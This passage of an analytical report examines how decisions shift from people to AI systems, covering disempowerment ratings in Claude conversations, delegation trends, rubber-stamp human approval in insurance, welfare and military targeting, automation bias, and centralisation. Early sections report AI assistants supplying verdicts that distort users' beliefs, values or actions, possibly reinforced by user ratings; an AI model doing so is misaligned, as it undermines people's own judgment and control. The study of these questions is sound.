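Action distortion is the type closest to delegation. Severe cases are very rare, but nearly 1 percent of conversations were rated moderate, which means that the user regularly hands over some significant decisions and keeps asking what to do. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have almost 900,000 such cases among them if its users behaved like Claude's.

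The severe rates are uncertain. On a test set, the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but one level is a quarter of the scale. If the model wrongly rated one in 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up 60 percent of the severe action cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

Moderate or severe potential of any type was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent (nearer 9.5 percent in Anthropic's summary). It was about 5 percent for society and culture and for healthcare, and below 1 percent for software. In many cases Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user appeared to send it unchanged. Users asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them, usually without pushing users in a direction they resisted.

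Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgments against their own. But users who had apparently come to believe something false, and acted on it, still gave high ratings. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore end up rewarding them for taking over people's judgment. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's models for scoring responses, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

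Interviews give a more favourable picture of daily AI use. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore, studied between April and June 2025. The team, led by Google researchers, used diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her faster promotion and higher pay, and a father felt better able to judge the specialists treating his autistic son.

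Participants rarely felt more able to influence large institutions or the course of AI itself, and many worried about becoming dependent. Mistakes hardly changed their habits. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot because she thought it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. In the delegation model, an agent that fails at something important should lose some of its principal's trust, but this failure seems to have mattered little to her compared with the help she had received.

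These two studies may partly describe the same events. One interview participant credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. If Claude had told her that he was toxic and that she should go, a classifier could have flagged the conversation for value judgment distortion, whether or not leaving was the right choice. Neither method can establish whether the AI helped her or distorted her judgment. The classifier has no access to her values, and her satisfaction is weak evidence because people who adopted false beliefs were satisfied too. The interviews also covered only people who still used AI every day, which excluded anyone who had regretted relying on it and stopped.

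### Whether people are delegating more

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has tracked delegation since early 2025. It calls a conversation "directive" when the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of directive conversations on Claude.ai rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. A broader measure, automation, also includes conversations in which the user responds only with brief corrections. It rose from 41 to 49 percent, then fell to 45 percent.

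Businesses delegated much more than consumers. *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (Campus Technology, 2025) reports that 77 percent of API transcripts in the September 2025 edition showed automation, compared with about half on the consumer site. By February 2026, however, automation had fallen sharply in the API data and collaborative use had risen slightly on Claude.ai, according to *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026). People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were also less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task. Experience therefore seems to affect delegation differently in the two products, since people approve fewer steps as they get used to Claude Code, while longtime Claude.ai users collaborate more.

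These declines don't necessarily mean that people took decisions back, because programming work was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code over the same period. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat service and delegate 40 of them. If they then move 20 of the delegated tasks to an agent, only 20 of the 80 tasks left on the chat service are delegated, or 25 percent, although people still delegate 40 of the 100 overall. The fall in the API data may have a similar cause, because Claude Code had grown to a large share of that traffic and it divides a job into many small calls that the classifier counts separately.

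Data from spring 2026 support this explanation. Anthropic used a five-point scale to rate how much Claude decided for itself, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more even when the kind of task was the same. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The difference in scores shrank to 0.26 points when both ran on the same class of model. How much people delegate therefore depends on the product as well as the model's ability, although people who want to delegate may simply choose Claude Code.

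The length of Claude Code's turns also suggests that ability isn't the only influence on how much people delegate to agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. In its autonomy study, Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, and concludes that people were letting agents do less than the agents could handle. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof saw something similar in the laboratory, where managers kept decisions that, in theory, they should have delegated.

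### One company's data, classified by its own models

Few comparable figures are available from other companies. Anthropic's autonomy study mentions two studies from 2025. An analysis of Perplexity, an AI search company, found that people mostly used its product for productivity and learning, and a survey of practitioners found that the agents businesses had deployed tended to be simple and supervised by people. Neither finding shows what share of decisions people make. Claude's users also differ from the general population. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data in 2026, about 30 percent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

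In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May to study their own questions. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. People still set the direction in nearly three quarters, and they usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

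The figure of more than half and the 0.8 percent of API actions that appeared irreversible measure different things. A lawyer's conversation about a contract affects the client, so it counts as consequential even if every action in it is reversible. The results also depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. A model answered the Stanford team's questions about each conversation, and Anthropic warns that conversations can end up in misleading categories if a question is badly phrased. The outside teams couldn't read the conversations to catch such mistakes.

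Another problem is that Claude was used to classify Claude's work, and a model might share the blind spots of the system it is rating. If Claude makes a choice while writing code without treating it as a decision, it may also fail to list it as one when reading the transcript. Anthropic did check some of the classifications against automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the classifier labelled as writing or changing code. But no automatic log records who made a decision, so the 70 and 20 percent figures are harder to check.

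The largest gap is probably non-interactive use, in which software starts an agent and nobody types prompts. Anthropic left it out of the Claude Code study and calls it a substantial share of activity. If it accounted for half of all planning decisions, and people made only 10 percent of those, people's overall share would be 40 percent instead of 70. Someone still decided to set up the automated process and what it was for, but thousands of decisions may follow that one without any person taking part.

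### From execution to goals

Someone who hires a builder can choose the house and leave the choice of screws to the builder without losing any control they care about. If execution decisions in Claude Code are similar, it hardly matters that Claude makes 80 percent of them. Scientists may be dividing their work with Claude in much the same way. In an Anthropic study of research use, data analysis made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions, while the scientists surveyed considered ideas and data gathering more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

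Some execution decisions have much larger effects. A personnel manager might ask an agent to rank 5,000 job applicants by years of experience and invite the top 500 to interview. If 400 applicants left that field blank, the agent has to decide how to treat them. If its code treats a blank as zero, all 400 lose their chance of an interview. The manager has made every planning decision, and a classifier would probably file the treatment of blanks under execution, as a choice about what code to write, even though it was the consequential decision for those applicants. A manager who knew the data well might have specified what to do with blanks, which is one reason expertise matters so much in these records.

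People could also lose control over planning gradually, if their skills fade as agents take over execution. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, users who seemed to be novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. It isn't clear whether delegating to Claude erodes skills. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, people who delegated most were as likely as others to report that they were learning more with AI, but people can feel that they are learning while they lose skills.

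A fall in users' share of planning decisions would be more direct evidence of a shift toward models, but the 70 percent figure is a seven-month average, so it can't show a trend. Anthropic suggests tracking experts' advantage over novices instead. If that advantage shrank, models would probably be supplying judgment that users now bring themselves.

Anthropic may offer an early sign of what happens as agents do more, although few workplaces resemble a company that builds them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive use there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Waiting for human input accounted for 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) in Fortune. Staff have real power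 over the work when agents depend on their input, but the delays give the company a reason to make agents ask less often. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and Wilmers and colleagues found that staff were building tools to monitor the agents instead.

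## When human approval stops being a check

People can approve an AI system's output even when they can't read all of it. Nominal approval is human sign-off that almost never changes the outcome, because the person signing lacks the time, information or incentive to contest it. An organisation can drift into nominal approval without changing its rules, much as experienced users of Claude Code stop approving each step. The best-documented cases come from welfare and health insurance, and involve software far simpler than the AI models of late 2026. The best-known military case, an American strike on an Iranian school, is harder to interpret because nobody has established what part AI played.

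### How a signature loses its effect

The time available to review each case is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of cases. If ten officials each work seven hours a day and share 140 cases, they have 30 minutes for each one. If software lets their agency open 4,200 cases a day and the agency hires no more officials, they have one minute for each.

Cigna, a US health insurer, used software called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay, and a company doctor signed the refusals. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim,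 the work would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 78 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that PxDx was a simple tool that sped up payment for routine procedures.

More time would not help a reviewer who sees only what the system presents. If an official receives a summary, a score and a recommended action all drawn from one faulty record, the three will be consistent and nothing on the screen will look wrong.

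Reviewers also have reasons to agree when they suspect a mistake. Suppose that approving a bad recommendation costs a reviewer 10 units of blame, since everyone else trusted the system too, while overruling a good one costs 40. Each override also takes paperwork worth 2 units. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, the expected costs are

- approve: 10*p*
- overrule: 2 + 40(1 − *p*)

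Overruling is better for the reviewer only when *p* is above 84 percent. If both mistakes carry a penalty of 40 units, the threshold falls to 52.5 percent. An employer can therefore turn a real check into a nominal one by changing how it treats reviewers who disagree, without altering the software.

A low override rate doesn't prove that approval is nominal. Reviewers will overrule 1 percent of a system's recommendations if it is right 99 percent of the time and they catch every error, but also if it is right 90 percent of the time and they catch only a tenth of the errors. Planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch would distinguish the two cases.

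### Automation bias

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add cognitive engagement to the time, information and incentive a reviewer needs, because someone with all three may still not think hard about the machine's answer. One result is automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to assess its output critically. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and the difference was 14 points after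 statistical adjustment.

Experience seems to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make their approval a reliable check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right on about 80 percent of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

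Other studies find much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure the bias, which is to count how often people abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the system. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) did this with 28 pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and found a rate of 7 percent. The experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer first may protect people, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison with the mammography study.

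Findings of automation bias also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. This suggests that some of the bias measured in laboratories occurs because participants have no reason to check the system's output.

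That is less reassuring than it sounds, because many real reviewers, like the online workers, work through a queue in which someone else suffers if they are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An employer creates the same condition by asking for a written explanation for overrides but not for approvals.

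### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of a battlefield. Officers can pick a target on the screen, choose from suggested ways to attack it, and send the order from the same program. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven has also used Anthropic's Claude since late 2024 to help compile lists of targets and rank them by importance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier US Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

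The United States used Maven in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to RUSI, a British defence institute. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Those are targets struck, and how many of them AI proposed is disputed. The Decoder, citing earlier press reports, writes that Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the tools generate "points of interest" and do not select targets, according to dev.ua. The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers, which isn't public. For 1,000 targets, 20 people working around the clock would have had 29 minutes per target, while 200 people working 12 hours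 each would have had almost two and a half hours. Planners had also chosen many of the targets long before the war. The figure of 1,000 a day is therefore grounds for concern, but it isn't enough to show that approval was nominal.

On that first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. The building had stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. A US official confirmed to the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the initial investigation pointed to the US military.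 The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Everything known about the cause comes from press reports whose sources are mostly unnamed. In July, 25 U.S. senators summarised these reports in a letter demanding the full investigation. An analyst reportedly noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then reviewed the site several more times without updating that database. CNN's sources, in a report carried by KEYT, also said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency" at the start of the war, bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

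Reports disagree about AI's role in the strike. Citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound probably came from a list that human analysts had built over decades. Klare wrote that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he also called AI's part in the strike unclear. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that Pentagon investigators had named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one contributing factor. An AI system may have moved an old entry up a list, only displayed it, or played no part.

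If the reports about the database are right, Minab is a case of nominal approval, whatever role AI played. Suppose each review of a target has a 50 percent chance of catching a school listed as a barracks. Five independent reviews would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But if every reviewer looks at the same outdated record, the chance of a miss stays close to 50 percent. Repeated approval made the entry look more reliable than it was. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

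Officials and companies all say a person makes the final decision. Cooper said humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC the same in an interview reposted by MyJoyOnline. When asked whether commanders short of time might order officers to rubber-stamp the system's output, he said this was a question for the military customers, who set the policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company doesn't know exactly how the military used its models, but thought the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that the two statements are hard to reconcile.

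These statements are probably true, but they cover only formal authority. An officer with the right to refuse presumably approved the strike. Real authority depends on whether that officer had any practical chance of discovering the school, which none of the statements addresses. For most strikes, outsiders may never be able to determine whether the approving officer had real authority. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson told Airwars there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had relied on AI.

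### Robodebt

Australia has completed an official inquiry into an automated system that harmed hundreds of thousands of people. The welfare department had long compared what benefit recipients reported earning with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer usually looked for evidence, such as payslips from an employer, before claiming that the person owed money. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, the department told recipients to explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't, software divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

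The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The student's annual income is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the software calculates that the student was overpaid $175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and it issues a debt notice for $2,275 even though the student owes nothing.

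In 2021, the judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, when he approved the settlement of a class action. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

Robodebt went further than nominal approval, because in many cases no officer examined the debt. The people who received the letters had to check the debts themselves, often without payslips from years earlier. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against these rulings, which were unpublished at that level of the tribunal, and kept using the method for everyone else. The scheme collapsed only after the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court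 in November 2019. The government announced refunds the following year.

The software applied one rule exactly as written, so it had not taken power for itself. Discretion moved from compliance officers to the ministers and senior officials who chose and defended that rule. People with formal authority eventually reversed the decision, which suggests that automated decisions can be taken back. But the reversal took more than four years, even though the error was simple enough to explain with one student's payslips.

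### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to be the most extreme case of giving formal authority to a machine. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister responsible for public procurement. He said it would make government tenders free of corruption.

Diella is known to have done much less. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. The decree that followed the announcement made Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister", so a human kept the legal authority. Rama said that decisions on tenders would gradually pass to Diella, but the government did not explain what human oversight there would be. Reports through the end of 2025 identify no contract that Diella awarded.

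If Diella starts choosing winners, real authority could lie with whoever writes the criteria and maintains the software. The state information agency had that role, working with Microsoft. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned people and ordinary contracts, not Diella's output. But they illustrate why replacing the officials who judge bids won't necessarily remove corruption, since bribes can go to the people who run the system instead.

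### Algorithms in health insurance

In the United States, the dispute is over whether insurers' employees were free to disagree with the software. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a model called nH Predict to estimate, from records of past patients, how many days of care an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length, and later within 1 percent. If so, a case manager who thought a patient needed 20 days when the model predicted 15 could not act on that view without missing the target. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides planning and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules and the terms of each plan.

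Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the model has a 90 percent error rate, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. This is weak evidence about the other refusals. Only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the plaintiffs, and those with the strongest cases are more likely to do so. The reversals therefore show that about 0.18 percent of refusals were wrong, but not how many of the rest were. The low appeal rate is also a problem, because an insurer that hears so few objections learns very little about its mistakes.

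In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. The families argue that their policies promised decisions by doctors and clinical staff. In March 2025 another federal judge let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx proceed. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

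*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee report that drew on internal records, provides better evidence of a change. UnitedHealth's Medicare plans refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the increase, since managers who wanted more refusals could have ordered them without it.

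### Where people do overrule the score

People don't always follow a machine's recommendation. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they gave a reason not to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Stevenson's (2018) finding that judges adjusted to the tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. In this case, the judges kept both formal and real authority.

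Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more selective. They used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling the highest scores required a supervisor's permission.

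The Allegheny workers had information independent of the score, including the caller's account and the family's records. Judges also hear about the case from other people, and no manager sets them a target for agreeing with the software. Judges often set bail within a few minutes, so ample time is not the explanation.

Fear of blame can also affect whether people override a tool. A judge may be publicly blamed for releasing a defendant who then kills someone, but nobody will ever know if a jailed defendant would have done no harm. The Kentucky tool mostly recommended release, so overruling it was often the safer choice for the judge. At an insurer with a 1 percent target, agreeing with the tool is safer. In both settings people may be protecting themselves, in which case a high override rate is no better evidence of careful judgment than a low one.

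In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, measured by pretrial misconduct, while the other 10 percent did better. Keeping decisions with people can therefore reduce accuracy, and a government that wants both human decisions and accuracy would have to find out which people improve on the algorithm.

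### When a worse system is good enough

The bail algorithm did better than most of the judges who overruled it, but several of the other systems were less capable than a careful person. An officer with a set of payslips would have seen at once that the student in the Robodebt case owed nothing. PxDx matched codes and could not read a patient's history. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

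Maven has changed since then, and better software might sometimes do more than the people it assists. Albergotti argues that a computer comparing old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school in Minab. But decisions had moved to these systems, or to the people who controlled them, without that improvement. Large advantages in speed and cost were enough, because quality is only one part of the capability gap.

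A lower-quality system can even be worth more to its owner. Suppose an insurer refuses claims of $200 each, and one refusal in five is a mistake. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. If the same share of wrongly refused patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer wrongly keeps an average of 0.2 × 0.95 × $200, or $38, per refused claim. Having a doctor spend five minutes on each claim would cost $12.50 at $150 an hour, and the insurer would also lose the $38 if the doctor caught the mistakes. Patients bear the cost of the errors, so the insurer has no financial reason to wait for a better system or give its doctors more time.

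## How AI can move decisions from local staff to headquarters

Robodebt and PxDx both produced avoidable errors because they left out facts that someone closer to the case could have checked. Economists argue more generally that people far from the facts decide badly, and this is one of the main arguments against running a company, let alone a country, from the centre. AI could weaken that argument, because software can now collect and read much more of what local staff know.

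### What the centre can't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued against economists who thought a planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. He said nobody could give the board the information it needed. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and a plant manager knows about an idle machine. The board can't get such facts from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal. Planners would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

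That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices provided it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. The price coordinates their decisions even though no one has all the information.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described a different limit, which he called bounded rationality. Even if every fact reached headquarters, nobody there could think about all of them. Suppose 500 shops each send 20 pages of news a day. At two minutes a page, one person would need 333 hours to read a single day's pages, so headquarters has to ignore most of them or leave the decisions to the shops.

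### A model of cafés and their headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model both limits mathematically and examine what happens when AI relaxes them. In one example, a chain of cafés has a headquarters and a manager in each café. The managers and headquarters first settle who owns the cafés, and the owner has the final say on anything the contracts leave open. Everyone then chooses how much effort to put into work that no contract can specify, such as finding out what the neighbours like to eat. Finally, they divide the profit according to what each party adds and what each could earn without the others.

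A manager who owns the café has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes than one who owns nothing, because the owner could break with headquarters, keep trading and still benefit from that knowledge.

The benefit of central ownership is the coordination gain, λ. If λ is 1.5, an extra hour of effort is worth one and a half times as much when headquarters runs several cafés together, perhaps because one can use another's surplus stock. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that would survive if headquarters dropped out. (It has nothing to do with the α for shared interests in Aghion and Tirole's model.)

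In this model, local ownership is always better if managers can't pass on what they know. An oven is useless without the manager who knows what to bake, so central ownership would remove the manager's fallback and gain nothing. This is Hayek's argument in mathematical form. But if AI can turn the manager's knowledge into data, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the oven, and central ownership becomes better if the coordination gain is large enough.

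Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI turns knowledge into data. It can digitise old records, pick up experts' rules of thumb from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper used to know best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find that in checkout data. A language model can read each shop's records without averaging them first, which answers part of Hayek's point about statistics. But it can only read what someone has recorded and passed on. The analyst's note about the school in Minab, for example, reportedly never reached the main targeting database.

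AI also eases Simon's limit. By 2025 some models could take in a couple of thousand pages at once, enough to read the day's news from all 500 shops in five passes. The model represents this limit with K, the number of local units that headquarters can process, out of N units in total. (N here is the number of cafés, not the effective number of deciders.) If all the cafés are alike, central ownership produces more value whenever

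λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 20 cafés and an α of 0.2, the right-hand side is about 4.9 if headquarters can process five cafés, and about 1.2 if it can process all 20. If λ is 1.5, the condition first holds when headquarters can process 17 cafés.

The condition comes from adding up the managers' incentives to make an effort. With 20 cafés, the rule for dividing profit gives a weight of about 0.45 to what a manager and headquarters produce as a pair, and 0.5 to what the manager could produce alone. Under local ownership, the total is 20 × (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 11.0. Under central ownership, each café that headquarters can process adds 0.45 × 1.5, or about 0.68. The total is therefore 10.9 with 16 cafés, slightly less than under local ownership, and 11.5 with 17.

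Central ownership could still be better when the condition fails, because headquarters makes an effort too. At K = 15, managers have weaker incentives under central ownership, but headquarters would work harder, because its incentives depend on K × λ, which is 22.5, compared with 20 under local ownership. We can't tell from the condition which effect is larger. In the model, a manager and headquarters also produce nothing as a pair if headquarters owns the café but can't process it. A real chain could let that manager carry on as before, so the model probably understates the value of central ownership when K is small.

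The model treats headquarters as a single party, so it doesn't distinguish between decisions made by executives and decisions made by their software. If K rises from 5 to 20 because software handles the other 15 cafés, the executives still understand only five. They have formal authority over all 20, but if they accept whatever the software recommends for the other 15, centralising those decisions has also given the software most of the real authority over them.

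The model also describes the arrangement that creates the most value, which companies don't always choose. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026), which is also theoretical, predicts a phase of "sustained centralization" in which better AI and more data move decisions towards the centre. This reduces autonomy in most jobs, except those that manage the AI. One reason for the phase is that managers at the centre may see no personal benefit in giving decisions back.

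### Cookies, Walmart and the growth of large retailers

Central control of shops is much older than modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating each store's orders. Category managers at headquarters chose what each store would stock.

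In both of these examples, the clearest that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give, software moved decisions from many people to fewer people, and people at headquarters still controlled the rules.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large retailers. The four biggest made less than 15 percent of US retail sales in the 1970s and make over 40 percent now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. If each company counts as one decider, a 40 percent share for four companies limits the effective number of deciders in retailing to at most 25, however many small shops there are.

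But treating a company as one decision-maker assumes that its decisions are centralised, which is what needs to be shown. A chain with 40 percent of the market might let every store manager choose the stock, in which case its growth would not have centralised those decisions. Large firms can also grow for reasons unrelated to information. Private-equity firms have bought many small businesses to merge them, and such "add-on" deals rose from 43 percent of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 percent in 2020. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links concentration to spending on information technology, but nearly all of it covers years before generative AI. They acknowledge that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

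### Fewer managers, larger teams

Companies that adopt AI seem to lose layers of management. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, found that investment in AI was associated with a larger share of junior staff and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, cites evidence from more than 3,100 US public companies that management layers disappeared after AI adoption, though the result is only marginally significant. Fortune (2026) reported in June that most of the biggest changes so far had come at companies with advanced digital systems.

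Removing a layer of management does not necessarily centralise control. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) shows that if a company removes a layer but still directs as many workers, the remaining managers must on average have more subordinates. A company with 1,000 workers and ten subordinates per manager needs three layers and 111 managers. With about 32 subordinates per manager, it needs two layers and 33 managers. The decisions of the other 78 managers might move up to the remaining managers, down to the workers, or into software, and the organisation chart would look the same in all three cases.

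Earlier technologies moved some decisions towards headquarters and others away from it. Bloom and colleagues (2014), whom Farach cites, found that information technology tended to decentralise firms, while communication technology tended to centralise them. For example, a clerk who can look up an answer doesn't need to ask the boss, but having a phone makes it easier to ask. AI can both answer the clerk's question and summarise every clerk's work for the boss, so past experience doesn't clearly predict which way it will move decisions. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* studied software that helps teams organise their own work, which isn't AI as such. Companies that adopted it hired fewer managers per worker and became more decentralised, apparently because staff needed less supervision.

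US managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and 50 percent more than in 2013, according to Gallup figures in HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026). But Gallup notes that the median has stayed at five or six, so a minority of very large teams accounts for the rise. The figures include companies that don't use AI.

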